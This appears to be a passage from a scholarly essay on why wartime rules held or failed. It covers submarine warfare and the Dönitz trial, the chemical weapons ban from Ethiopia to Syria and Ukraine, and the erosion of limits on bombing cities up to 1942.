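The navy never changed its written rules to match. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried a written authorisation for unrestricted warfare, because its captain was about to do what his handbook prohibited. When the navy reissued the handbook in April 1944, after more than two years of sinking ships without warning, the new edition still bound submarines to Article 22.

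That left captains to decide for themselves where unrestricted warfare stopped. Slade Cutter, one of the most successful, sank three Japanese fishing boats in three days with no survivors and was disgusted by it. He asked Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, what to do about such boats, and Lockwood told him to "let your conscience be your guide". Cutter left them alone after that, but other captains went on sinking them.

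Dudley Morton of the USS *Wahoo* went further on 26 January 1943. After sinking the transport *Buyo Maru*, he had his crew fire on the survivors and their lifeboats, reasoning that every soldier who got ashore might kill an American. In all, 195 British Indian prisoners of war and 87 Japanese died from the torpedoes, the gunfire, drowning and fighting in the water. No superior censured Morton. Holwitt calls the shooting a direct consequence of the decision to wage unrestricted warfare, although he concedes that Morton might have done the same under the old rules.

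### The Dönitz judgment

On 14 January 1946 a British prosecutor read the tribunal an order from Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarine fleet and later the whole navy. War Order 154, from the first winter of the war, told crews not to rescue anyone from the ships they sank. It also told captains to disregard the weather and the distance from land, which determined under the 1936 text whether a lifeboat was safe. Nuremberg Media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021) describes the session.

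A German submarine torpedoed the *Laconia*, a ship carrying Italian prisoners, and asked others by radio to respect the rescue, but an Allied aircraft attacked it. Dönitz then issued a second order against rescue in 1942. His counsel, the naval lawyer Otto Kranzbühler, argued that a submarine had to help survivors only if this endangered neither the boat nor its mission. According to the Harvard Law School transcript, he also pointed out that the British Admiralty had forbidden its ocean-going merchant ships to help the victims of submarines.

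Kranzbühler also put written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American Pacific Fleet. His stated aim, quoted in Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, was to show that the American navy had interpreted the London rules exactly as the German navy had, and that German conduct was therefore legal. This went further than arguing that the Allies had done the same thing, and if the tribunal had accepted it, the rules would have lost most of their legal meaning as well as their practical effect. Nimitz answered that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

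The tribunal separated the charges:

- It declined to convict Dönitz for attacks on armed British merchant ships, given the part those ships played in Britain's defence.
- It found that sinking neutral ships without warning in declared zones broke the 1936 Protocol. States had signed it knowing that both sides had used such zones in the previous war, and had made no exception for them.
- It found that his orders against rescue also broke the Protocol. A commander who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship pass.
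- It was not satisfied that he had deliberately ordered the killing of survivors.

The judges then declined to base any part of Dönitz's sentence on these breaches, citing the Skagerrak order and Nimitz's answers. He served ten years for other crimes. Three American naval officers who attended the trial to study his case objected even to this, and in the Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz* they called the prosecution of military men an anomaly.

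The tribunal did not address the bombing of cities, but its judgment helped preserve the submarine rule in law by treating the sinkings as breaches. Under the International Court's later test, a rule survives when violations are treated this way. However, the tribunal did not punish the breaches, and no court tried any Allied officer for the same conduct. Holwitt argues that the American campaign legitimised the German one and ended the non-combatant status of merchant sailors. This seems too strong as a statement of law, given what the judges found about neutral ships, but it describes fairly well what navies expected to do next. Nimitz told the tribunal that the United States would probably fight the same way in future naval wars.

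### The San Remo Manual

States have never replaced the 1936 text. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Proces-Verbale relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* lists it as in force, and Tonga and Fiji confirmed in the 1970s that it still bound them after independence. The ICRC says the text "proved insufficient" in the Second World War. According to the ICRC, governments did not take up a new general treaty on naval war, so officials and independent experts wrote non-binding guidelines instead.

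The result was the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994). It applies the same rules to submarines, surface ships and aircraft, and its drafters noted that the 1936 Protocol remained in force. But it allows attacks on an enemy merchant ship that has become a military objective, for example by sailing in a convoy under enemy escort, resisting search, gathering intelligence or carrying military materials. The 1936 text left open whether carrying weapons made a merchant ship a target. Under the Manual, an enemy merchant ship may be attacked if its weapons could damage a warship, although light arms for defence against pirates do not count. Neutral ships keep more protection, and carrying guns is not in itself a reason to attack them. Declaring a zone does not release a navy from any of these duties.

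These exceptions would have made many of the sinkings of 1939–45 lawful, since armed ships, convoys and military cargoes were common, but they would not have covered an order to sink everything. Holwitt doubts that navies will follow even this version, because the commander of a nuclear submarine is unlikely to give up concealment to search an unarmed freighter.

### Why the rule failed

One explanation is that the rule made submarines largely ineffective against merchant shipping. American doctrine before the war supports this. It told submarines not even to try to stop and search a merchant ship sailing alone, because the ship might have guns, and allowed surprise attacks only on convoys, troopships and clearly armed ships. Japanese ships mostly sailed alone until March 1944, so Holwitt concludes that a navy bound by this doctrine could hardly have attacked Japan's trade at all. Germany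 had few ways other than submarines to cut off Britain's supplies, whereas an army that gave up gas still had its artillery.

Holwitt also blames the treaties for failing to prohibit armed merchant ships, which he says made the old rules impossible to follow. This explanation fits the autumn of 1939, when Germany permitted attacks without warning on armed ships before it permitted them on others. It does not explain the American decision, because Stark's order applied to every Japanese ship, armed or not, and he sent it before any American submarine had gone out and met one.

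The value of cutting off an enemy's trade explains more of why the rules were abandoned. Japan began the war with about 6.3 million tons of merchant shipping, and American submarines sank almost 4.8 million tons of merchant ships. By early 1945 almost no oil from Southeast Asia was reaching Japan, and after the surrender its cabinet named the loss of shipping as the greatest cause of defeat. Only about 16,000 men went to sea in the American submarines. Of Japan's 122,000 merchant sailors, 27,000 died, and the shortage of food killed an unknown but probably far larger number of soldiers and civilians.

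Navies chose unrestricted warfare before they knew whether it would work. American submarines sank only 180 ships in 1942 because of faulty torpedoes and timid captains, but the United States did not go back to the old rules. Germany returned to unrestricted warfare after it had failed in 1917, and failed again. *Commerce Raiding* (Elleman and Paine, 2013) explains both defeats by the fact that Britain, as a sea power, had time to organise the protection of its trade. The hope of a decisive result seems to have been enough for navies to abandon the rules.

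Legro (2014), in *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, argues instead that the organisational cultures of military bureaucracies shape what states want, and so whether they cooperate. American submarine crews are a difficult case for this view. Richard Voge, who commanded one of the submarines, wrote that they had prepared for "an orthodox, an ethical war" and found Stark's order as startling as the Japanese attack, yet they carried it out at once. Culture may better explain the actions of the planners in Washington. According to Holwitt, only naval officers had seriously studied between the wars what submarines could do to an enemy's trade, while civilian leaders saw this as a matter of law and morality. Those civilians had almost no part in the decision.

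## How the restored gas ban held and failed, 1935 to 2026

The Protocol had been in general force for less than eight years when one member first used gas against another. Armies had kept using gas before then. Spain used it against Berber rebels in Morocco until 1927, and French aircraft dropped mustard agent near Fez, as The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) recounts. Mustard agent is an oily liquid that blisters skin, eyes and lungs and can stay dangerous on the ground for days. The ban would not have covered such campaigns against colonial rebels even after it took effect in 1928.

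### Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36

Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, trace the growing tension to a clash at Wal Wal in December 1934, ten months before Italian troops crossed the border. Italy had belonged to the Protocol since 1928, and Ethiopia joined around the time of the invasion. Ethiopia had little other protection against gas, since its soldiers had hardly any masks and many went barefoot.

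The Italian advance was slow, and in November Mussolini dismissed the commander, General De Bono. On 28 December, according to TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*, Mussolini authorised De Bono's successor, Pietro Badoglio, to use gas. Italian aircraft dropped mustard agent in bombs and later sprayed it. Haile Selassie's *Appeal to The League of Nations* (1936) accused Italy of exterminating a nation "by barbarous means" and described aircraft following one another so closely that their spray formed an unbroken sheet over soldiers, villagers, cattle and rivers.

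The Italian press denied that Italy had used gas. One newspaper suggested that flame-throwers or incendiary bombs had caused the burns in the photographs, or that the Ethiopians had mishandled gas of their own. Italian officials later argued that the Protocol allowed reprisals against an enemy who committed atrocities. Like Germany in 1915, Italy offered excuses that made sense only if there was a rule against using gas.

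Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, raised the matter on 8 April 1936 in the League committee handling the war. Press Association's *Geneva Committee* reports that he said the ban had no exceptions and asked whether international conventions were worth anything. Britain's own acceptance of the ban had exceptions. He also asked whether the Red Cross had sent any information. Its doctors in Ethiopia had seen gas victims, but the organisation would not give their reports to the League for fear of compromising its neutrality. In the House of Lords, Robert Cecil, who had pressed the League to deal with gas in the 1920s, held up a telegram from the emperor's daughter describing seven days of continuous bombing, as Time reported.

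On 20 April the League Council passed a resolution that every member except Italy accepted, according to Hansard (1936). In it, the Council reminded the belligerents of the Protocol but attached no penalty. The League had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy, for the invasion rather than the gas attacks, and it lifted them in July, two months after Addis Ababa fell. No court tried any Italian for the gas attacks, and the Italian defence ministry first admitted them in 1996.

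### Japan in China, 1937–45

Japan had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so it owed China no duty under the treaty. Its army began with tear gas in 1937, went on to agents that cause violent sneezing and vomiting, and was using mustard by 1939. Historians working from Japanese army orders count 375 uses in the battle for Wuhan alone, between August and October 1938. China had few masks and no gas to retaliate with. It protested to the League, which passed another resolution recalling that international law condemned gas.

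The Japanese army made almost no use of gas against American troops. In June 1942 President Roosevelt warned that if Japan went on gassing the Chinese, the United States would retaliate in kind. Japanese commanders continued for a time, and by most accounts Tokyo ordered a halt in 1944, when American bombers were coming within reach of Japan. The post-war tribunal in Tokyo convicted nobody for gas warfare.

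### The main powers hold back, 1939–45

In September 1939 Britain and France asked Germany whether it would observe the Protocol, and Germany replied that it would if they did. Apart from minor and disputed incidents, neither side used gas in battle in Europe. Germany meanwhile murdered huge numbers of Jews and other captives in gas chambers, so a general horror of gas cannot explain its restraint on the battlefield. The murders also count against the popular idea that Hitler held back because British gas had temporarily blinded him in 1918.

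Leaders on both sides considered using gas. In June 1940, when Britain expected an invasion, the head of its army, Sir John Dill, proposed spraying mustard gas on German troops as they landed, which would have been first use. One of his staff objected that people might begin to wonder whether it mattered who won. Dill withdrew the paper, but Churchill liked the idea, and the air force prepared to carry it out.

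German chemists had discovered tabun, a nerve agent that can kill within minutes by stopping the victim's breathing, and German factories eventually made about 12,000 tonnes of it. The Allies had no comparable weapon. Otto Ambros, who oversaw production, later said that Hitler had asked him in May 1943 what the Allies had. Ambros mistakenly replied that they could probably make nerve agents too, since some of the chemistry had been in print for decades. Hitler did not order an attack.

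Both sides kept gas close to the front in case the other used it first. In December 1943 German bombers hit the Italian port of Bari and sank an American ship secretly carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. The leaking mustard injured more than 600 servicemen and merchant sailors, killing over 80 of them. It also killed an unknown number of townspeople.

Churchill came closest to ordering the use of gas in the summer of 1944, when German flying bombs were falling on London. In a minute of 6 July he asked his chiefs of staff for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He would use it if Britain's survival were at stake or if it would shorten the war by a year. He wrote that morality was irrelevant, because everyone had used gas in the last war without complaint from the churches, while the bombing of open cities, once forbidden, was now routine. He compared the change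 to women's skirts going from long to short. The planners replied at the end of the month that gas would slow the Allied armies in France and expose London to retaliation. Churchill was not convinced, but he complained that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors" at once and dropped the idea.

The American discussion of using gas came last. In late May 1945, with heavy fighting on Okinawa, the army chief, General George Marshall, suggested using gas on Japanese soldiers who held out in caves and bunkers. He thought it no less humane than flame-throwers, and that the government might be able to deal with public opposition. In June the army's chemical service proposed gas attacks on Japanese cities, which it thought might kill five million people. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, pointed to Roosevelt's public promise in 1943 never to use gas first. Japan surrendered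 before President Truman had to decide.

### Fear, neglect and stigma

The obvious explanation is fear of retaliation, which fits the choice of victims better than any other. Italy used gas against an enemy that had none, and Japan used it against the Chinese but not the Americans. Ambros's answer seems to have swayed Hitler through fear alone. The means to retaliate certainly existed, since The Trench notes that the share of independent states with an offensive chemical programme was never higher than on the eve of the Second World War. Britain had issued about 38 million gas masks to civilians by the time war broke out.

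But fear does not explain the American case. By the summer of 1945, Japan could hardly have harmed an American city with gas or any other weapon. Fear also does not explain the German case well in the last weeks of the war, when the regime had little left to lose and still had its tabun. Before the war, governments also feared the bombing of their cities, perhaps more than gas alone, and they bombed each other's cities anyway.

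Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), a study of British and German restraint, argues that armies held back because gas did not suit the way they meant to fight. The German army planned fast offensives, and an attacker who spreads mustard gas must cross the contaminated ground in masks and heavy clothing. The British army treated gas mainly as something to defend against. Frederic Brown, an American officer, had argued similarly in 1968 that armies had never properly absorbed the weapon. The best evidence for this is the planners' reply to Churchill, because he wanted to use gas and the soldiers talked him out of it. Legro also compares the gas ban with the submarine rule, which was at least as clear but which navies abandoned almost immediately. How well a rule was drafted evidently mattered less than whether the armed forces wanted to break it.

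Legro's theory does not explain Japan's conduct well. The same army, with the same habits, gassed the Chinese but not the Americans. Marshall, a career soldier, wanted to try gas in 1945, while the objection rested on a politician's promise. The First World War also fits the theory poorly, since armies with no tradition of gas warfare took it up within months of the Germans starting.

Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), explains the restraint mainly by stigma. He argues that the treaties set gas apart from other weapons before anyone had properly weighed its effects, and that the stigma lasted. By 1918 battlefield commanders were firing gas shells on their own authority, but after 1925 the use of gas became a decision for heads of government. Flame-throwers were treated differently, and units did not ask Roosevelt's permission each time they used them. When Roosevelt promised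 in 1943 not to use gas first, he said that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed it. He was quoting Elihu Root's 1922 sentence almost word for word, although the United States had refused to ratify the treaty that contained it.

The hardest cases for Price's account are the Ethiopian and Chinese victims, because a stigma attached to gas as such should have protected them too. Price answers that the ban had grown up as a rule among "civilised" nations, and that Europeans did not count everyone as civilised. That is probably true of Italian attitudes, but a simpler explanation is that Ethiopia could not retaliate. Churchill's minute is evidence both for and against Price, since he thought the taboo absurd but still listed the parsons among his opponents.

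Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason Germany and its enemies did not use gas against each other. In the Pacific, that fear had nearly gone by 1945, and the stigma against gas, in the form of Roosevelt's promise, was one of the few things still keeping the United States from using it. It is impossible to know whether the stigma would have held through an invasion of Japan.

### Iraq and the second rebuilding, 1983 to 1997

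Egypt, a party to the Protocol since 1928, used gas in Yemen's civil war between 1963 and 1967, and the United Nations did not investigate. The United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and denied that the Protocol covered either. The worst breach came in the Iran-Iraq War, which Iraq began in 1980.

Iran and Iraq both belonged to the Geneva Protocol. Iraq was using mustard gas against Iranian troops by 1983, and in 1984 it became the first state to use a nerve agent in battle. That March, UN experts confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun, a nerve agent. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but did not name Iraq as the user until March 1986. The United States feared an Iranian victory and kept sharing intelligence with Baghdad. An American estimate put Iranian gas casualties above 50,000. On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town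 inside Iraq, and killed somewhere between 3,200 and 5,000 people. That July Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted that his country had used gas but said Iran had used it first.

Iran had little or no gas when Iraq's gas attacks began. In 1991, Iraq still had large stocks but did not use them against the American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait. The coalition had hinted at a devastating response if it did.

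The first repair to the ban was a way to investigate alleged violations. The Protocol had no inspectors, but it gave the UN a legal basis for sending some, as Zanders points out. In November 1987 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate any use that a member state reported. The Secretary-General can send experts without waiting for the Security Council, where a permanent member could block the inquiry. The experts can establish the facts but cannot punish anyone.

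The larger repair to the ban was the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993 and in force since April 1997. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, make, keep or transfer chemical weapons, whatever an enemy does. In the invented war between Carrow and Dunmere, the convention would bar Carrow from answering gas shells with gas shells, and Carrow would no longer have any.

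In 1925 the Geneva delegates gave up on controlling gas itself because the same chemicals had ordinary uses. One expert warned them that a factory could switch to war production almost overnight. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by counting any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps types and quantities that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine to treat water, but using it to fill bombs is illegal. The Convention lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare, which settles the old argument over tear gas in Vietnam for the Convention's members.

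A member must declare its stocks and factories and destroy them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Convention's agency in The Hague, check the work as it is done. They also visit civilian chemical plants. A member that suspects another of hiding something can demand an inspection at short notice, but none did in the Convention's first 25 years. By July 2023 the members had destroyed everything they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The OPCW now has 193 members.

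The punishment for Iraq's gas attacks came separately and late. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council made it give up its chemical weapons. In 2005, a Dutch court convicted Frans van Anraat, a businessman who had sold Iraq ingredients for mustard gas. In 2010, an Iraqi court sentenced Ali Hassan al-Majid to death for the gas attack on Halabja. By then the United States had invaded Iraq and overthrown the government he had served.

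### Syria, 2013 to 2026

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, another nerve agent, hit Ghouta, an opposition-held area outside Damascus. The American government estimated that they killed about 1,400 people. Experts working under the Secretary-General's 1987 mechanism confirmed that sarin had been used but had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets. Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Convention, declared its stocks and let the OPCW supervise their removal and destruction. Most of this work was finished within a year, during a civil war.

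The attacks went on, and in 2014 the government began dropping cylinders of chlorine from helicopters. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed it for several attacks before Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the agency name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its first report under this power, quoted by Al-Bab (2020), found that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on a hospital in Ltamenah on 25 March 2017 and a sarin bomb near the town five days later, when Syria was supposed to have no sarin. Damascus and Moscow called the OPCW team illegal and said that opponents had staged the attacks, a claim they repeated about the 2018 attack on Douma, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

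The latest report shows how much work it takes to rule that out. The OPCW (2026) examined an attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 that injured 35 named people and killed nobody. Its investigators still had the cylinder, manufactured in 2001 to hold chlorine.

- Rust on the neck contained seven times as much chloride as rust on the body, which fits gas escaping from the top.
- The brass valve had lost zinc in a way that pointed to chlorine gas.
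- Simulations put the impact at 120 metres a second and nearly vertical, and nothing near the site was high enough for anyone to have dropped the cylinder by hand at that speed.
- The metal cradle with fins around the cylinder was new in October 2016 and became the government's standard design only later. Anyone faking the attack would have had to guess this in advance.

The investigators concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped it. This standard is lower than a criminal court's, and the team cannot convict individuals or formally find a state in breach. The evidence against staging is still strong, particularly the point about the cradle. The report appeared in January 2026, more than nine years after the attack and over a year after rebels overthrew Assad. This was the team's first investigation in which Syria cooperated.

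American missiles struck Syrian targets in 2017, and American, British and French missiles struck again in 2018. In 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time it had done this to any member. None of this made Assad give up the weapons he had hidden. In May 2026 inspectors working with the new government found dozens of undeclared munitions. Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* gives the Syrian count as 54 aerial bombs, similar to those used at Ltamenah in 2017, and 25 munitions resembling the Ghouta rockets. The authorities also detained 18 people.

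The find supports the earlier attributions and shows the limit of the Convention's inspections. The OPCW had verified the destruction of what Syria declared, but Syria had lied. Assad's government listed 26 sites, and the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved. Syria's envoy told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration even now (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

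The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, as Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported. In August it watched the destruction of 42 munitions, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that the agency is running out of money because members, above all the United States, have not paid their dues on time, so the remaining work may stall.

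### Ukraine, 2022 to November 2026

The main issue in Ukraine is CS, a common tear gas. Ukraine says that Russian drones drop CS grenades into trenches and buildings to force soldiers into the open, where other weapons can kill them. The OPCW (2024) reported that its laboratories had found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. They found it in more grenades from the front the following February and June. The agency did not say who had used them. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes a note from the agency's secretariat explaining that its task "was never to look at where the grenades came from". Members gave the agency the power to name perpetrators in 2018, but that power applied to Syria.

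Ukraine therefore ran its own investigation, with OPCW help, and published its findings on 17 November 2026. The report documents only one attack, in September 2024, and relies partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that appears to show a drone dropping the grenade. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, describes it as the first inquiry to connect the gas to the Russian military. By Ukraine's own count, there have been 14,000 similar incidents since 2022, including 3,000 in which soldiers needed medical care. Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, while the OPCW said that Ukraine's handling of evidence met OPCW standards. Russia also accuses Ukraine of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from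 the First World War. TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis* reports that Moscow requested its own OPCW investigation in July 2025.

Other members have reacted more quickly than in the 1980s. UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body* reported that on 24 November Russia failed for the fourth time running to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. The next day 34 states and the European Union called on Russia to stop its alleged use of chemical weapons and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain said the norm was under more pressure than at any time since 1993.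 It also cited Russian nerve-agent poisonings outside the war and allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan.

Soldiers in a trench cannot tell at once whether the gas that has landed among them is tear gas or something far deadlier, such as sarin. An army that routinely uses one gas also makes it easier to introduce another, and the German army's first chemical shells in 1914 contained irritants too. Some governments may still be tempted to tolerate tear gas because it is far less deadly.

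### Whom the ban protected

Since 1925 the ban has mostly held between states that could retaliate with gas, or whose allies could. Governments broke it against Ethiopians, Chinese, Yemenis, Iranians, Kurds and Syrians, almost none of whom could retaliate in kind. The Protocol achieved restoration in conduct, as defined earlier, among the powers that had gassed each other in the First World War, but did very little for anyone else. There is stronger evidence that those powers obeyed the rule than that they held back because of it.

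Each repair took years, and some breaches led to none. The Protocol was signed ten years after Ypres and came into force three years later. The Convention was signed about ten years after Iraq first used mustard gas and came into force about four years after that. After Ghouta, it took five years to create a body that could name the attacker in Syria, and almost thirteen to find the hidden munitions. Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia led to no new rule, because the Protocol, which Italy had broken, was still in force.

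The second rebuilding also removed the threat of retaliation with gas, which had probably protected the great powers in 1939–45. A state that obeys the Convention has no gas, so it must rely on sanctions, conventional force or the disapproval of other governments, all of which Assad endured for years.

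## City bombing and the restraints left unrepaired, 1923 to 1957

In a minute of July 1944, Churchill described the bombing of open cities as once forbidden and now routine. Gas was banned by treaty, but the limits on bombing rested on the old Hague article about undefended places, a set of draft rules that no government had ratified, and a few public promises. These limits broke down within two and a half years of the outbreak of war in 1939, and by 1957 states had still not replaced them.

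### The limits before 1939

The Washington conference that produced the gas article of 1922 also set up a commission of jurists to draft rules for aircraft. The jurists met at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923. They dropped the test of whether a town was defended and made the lawfulness of a raid depend on its target. Article 22, in the ICRC's *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians. Article 24 allowed bombing only against a military objective, meaning something whose destruction would give the attacker an obvious military advantage. It listed the permitted targets: troops, military works and depots, important arms factories, and transport lines in military use.

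Article 24 was strictest about places far from the fighting on land. If an arms factory stood in a residential district 200 kilometres behind the front, and a crew could hit it only by bombing the whole district, the crew had to leave it alone. Close to the front, a commander could bomb a town if enough troops had gathered there to justify the danger to its inhabitants. A state that broke the article had to pay compensation.

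No government ratified the rules, though a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1934) thought them the best draft so far of a future convention. At the Geneva disarmament conference, Britain's draft convention of March 1933 would have restricted bombing except for "police purposes in certain outlying regions", which in practice meant rebellious parts of its empire. Bogliolo Piancastelli de Siqueira argues that the wish to keep this exception prevented an agreement. The exception did harm, and a critic in the Commons was still calling it disastrous five years later (Hansard (1938)). But the British government had said in July 1933 that it would not let the exception block a convention, and Germany left the conference that October.

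By 1938 German and Italian aircraft were bombing towns in Spain, and Japanese aircraft were bombing towns in China. On 21 June the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told the Commons that three principles of international law applied to war from the air as they did on land and at sea (Hansard (1938)):

1. Deliberate attacks on civilians are illegal.
2. Airmen may aim only at legitimate military objectives that they can identify.
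3. They must take reasonable care not to bomb civilians nearby.

In the same speech Chamberlain said that no generally agreed code of air warfare existed. He asked whether a church became a military objective if a division used it as a headquarters. He also doubted that anyone could say where reasonable care ended when a bomber flying at 300 miles an hour had to release its bombs miles from the target.

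That September, the League of Nations Assembly adopted the three principles almost word for word, without dissent. The resolution called them "a necessary basis for any subsequent regulations" (National Library of New Zealand). Its preamble stated that bombing civilians was already illegal but that specific rules were urgently needed. Germany, Italy and Japan, whose aircraft were doing most of the bombing, had all left the League. In March 1939 a minister told the Commons that practical steps were "under consideration" (Hansard (1939)).

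The British government had already considered limits on bombing and dropped them. In July 1938 it set up a committee under Sir William Malkin, the Foreign Office's legal adviser. London was vulnerable and the German air force was stronger, so Britain stood to gain from limits. The committee's proposals, which Bogliolo Piancastelli de Siqueira found in the archives, would have confined most bombing on land to within ten miles of the attacker's own forces, but allowed attacks on troops, depots and supply columns up to fifty miles away. They would have ruled out attacks on factories in the enemy's interior. The committee also considered a ban on most bombing at night. By January 1939 officials had abandoned the proposals, partly because they saw little chance that other states would agree. Bomber Command, the bombing arm of the Royal Air Force (RAF), was by then planning a force that would fly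 only at night.

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked each government to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided its enemies observed the same rules (State Department, Office of the Historian, 1939). All the major powers accepted. The condition worked like a no-first-use reservation to the gas treaty, except that bombing was already under way. Later that month, in *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, Roosevelt wrote that reports from Poland had shocked him and that he hoped the belligerents would renew their orders.

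### Whether the limits were law

Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from 1942, wrote after the war that there was "no international law at all" on the use of aircraft. In *Air War and the Law of War*, Parks (1990), a senior international lawyer for the US Army, thought Harris more right than wrong. Parks blamed governments for failing to agree on practical limits in the forty years before the war, and thought the wording of the 1923 rules had doomed them because it suited clear-cut situations rather than real combat.

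Heinz Marcus Hanke took the opposite view in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 1993. In a passage that von Bernstorff and Mensching quote, he argued that the 1923 rules played "a decisive part" in forming binding customary law before the war. The British air-law writer James Spaight, a former Air Ministry official, had also thought that states accepted the limitation of bombing to military objectives as the core of the law.

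The argument for a customary rule rests mainly on what governments said. Chamberlain called his principles existing law, and the League's Assembly agreed. In January 1939 the League's Council condemned particular raids in Spain as contrary to international law, according to Papers Past's *League Resolutions*, so states treated such raids as breaches rather than as a new practice. What governments did supports the argument less. Britain and France had bombed villages and towns in their colonies and mandated territories throughout the 1920s, and when France bombarded Damascus in 1925, the League commission supervising the territory expressed regret but found nothing abnormal.

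The ban on deliberately attacking civilians was probably law by 1939, but the detailed limits in Article 24 probably were not. Nobody had agreed on what counted as a military objective, so a government could accept all three of Chamberlain's principles and still bomb a great deal.

### From the instructions of 1939 to the directive of 1942

In September 1938, Britain instructed Bomber Command that in the opening stages of a war it must attack only targets that were "manifestly and unmistakably military on the narrowest interpretation of the term". Crews were to avoid targets in populated areas even where an attack would be lawful. Britain entered the war under similar instructions a year later.

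Germany also issued instructions on air warfare in 1939. Its air force manual had rejected terror attacks on cities in principle since 1935, but allowed them as reprisals. A German officer's diary, cited by von Bernstorff and Mensching, records Hitler telling his commanders in October 1939 that he would publicly promise to respect international rules but would attack open cities anyway. German aircraft had already bombed Warsaw heavily. Britain still found restraint expedient that month, but a British air marshal argued that Germany's conduct in Poland had released Britain from its promise to Roosevelt and that only expediency now governed British bombing.

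Britain and Germany loosened their limits on bombing in stages during 1940. On 14 May German aircraft destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, and the next day the British cabinet authorised raids on industrial targets east of the Rhine. New British instructions that summer allowed attacks on military objectives "in the widest sense" and accepted some civilian deaths as unavoidable. A German directive of 1 August reserved to Hitler the decision to order terror raids as reprisals. Later that month German bombers hit central London, probably by mistake, and the RAF raided Berlin. In September Germany began its long campaign against London, and in October the British air staff told Bomber Command to attack German morale as well as oil plants. Each government described its next step as an answer to the other's last one. If these raids were reprisals, they failed to achieve the purpose that would have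 justified them, which was to make the other side stop.

Technical failure also pushed the RAF toward bombing cities. Its crews flew at night because German fighters shot down too many of them by day, and at night they could seldom find a factory. In August 1941 a study of their photographs found that only about one in three of the aircraft thought to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The RAF chose larger targets, although Article 24 would have required it to stop bombing those it could not hit. A Bomber Command letter of July 1941 had already proposed continuous attacks on the working-class and industrial areas of selected towns.

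The directive of 14 February 1942 made this the main policy, and area bombardment was no longer a side effect of aiming at something else. Bomber Command was now to concentrate on the morale of enemy civilians, "in particular the industrial workers". The next day Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, wanted it made clear that the aiming points were built-up areas, not the dockyards or aircraft factories within them. In November he set out his aims for the next two years, which included destroying six million homes and killing 900,000 people.

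Spaight later defended area bombing on legal grounds. He argued that because aircraft could reach the people who made weapons as well as those who fired them, the law had to distinguish arms workers, whom an enemy could attack, from other civilians. The French jurist Louis Rolland had made a similar argument in 1916. But James Garner, who largely agreed with Rolland, held that workers regained their immunity when they went home, and Bomber Command was aiming at their homes. Spaight also reasoned that area bombing could not be illegal if it was the only way a state could destroy arms centres, although the drafters of 1923 had considered the same problem and concluded the opposite.

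The government did not defend the policy so openly at the time. In October 1943 Harris asked the Air Ministry to announce that his bombers aimed to destroy cities and kill German workers. The ministry refused and kept saying that the bombers attacked military targets, partly because a few bishops and members of Parliament had objected to the raids. Even so, the denials suggest that ministers knew the policy broke a rule their public believed in. The denials may have helped the rule survive in law, but they did not protect the people being bombed.

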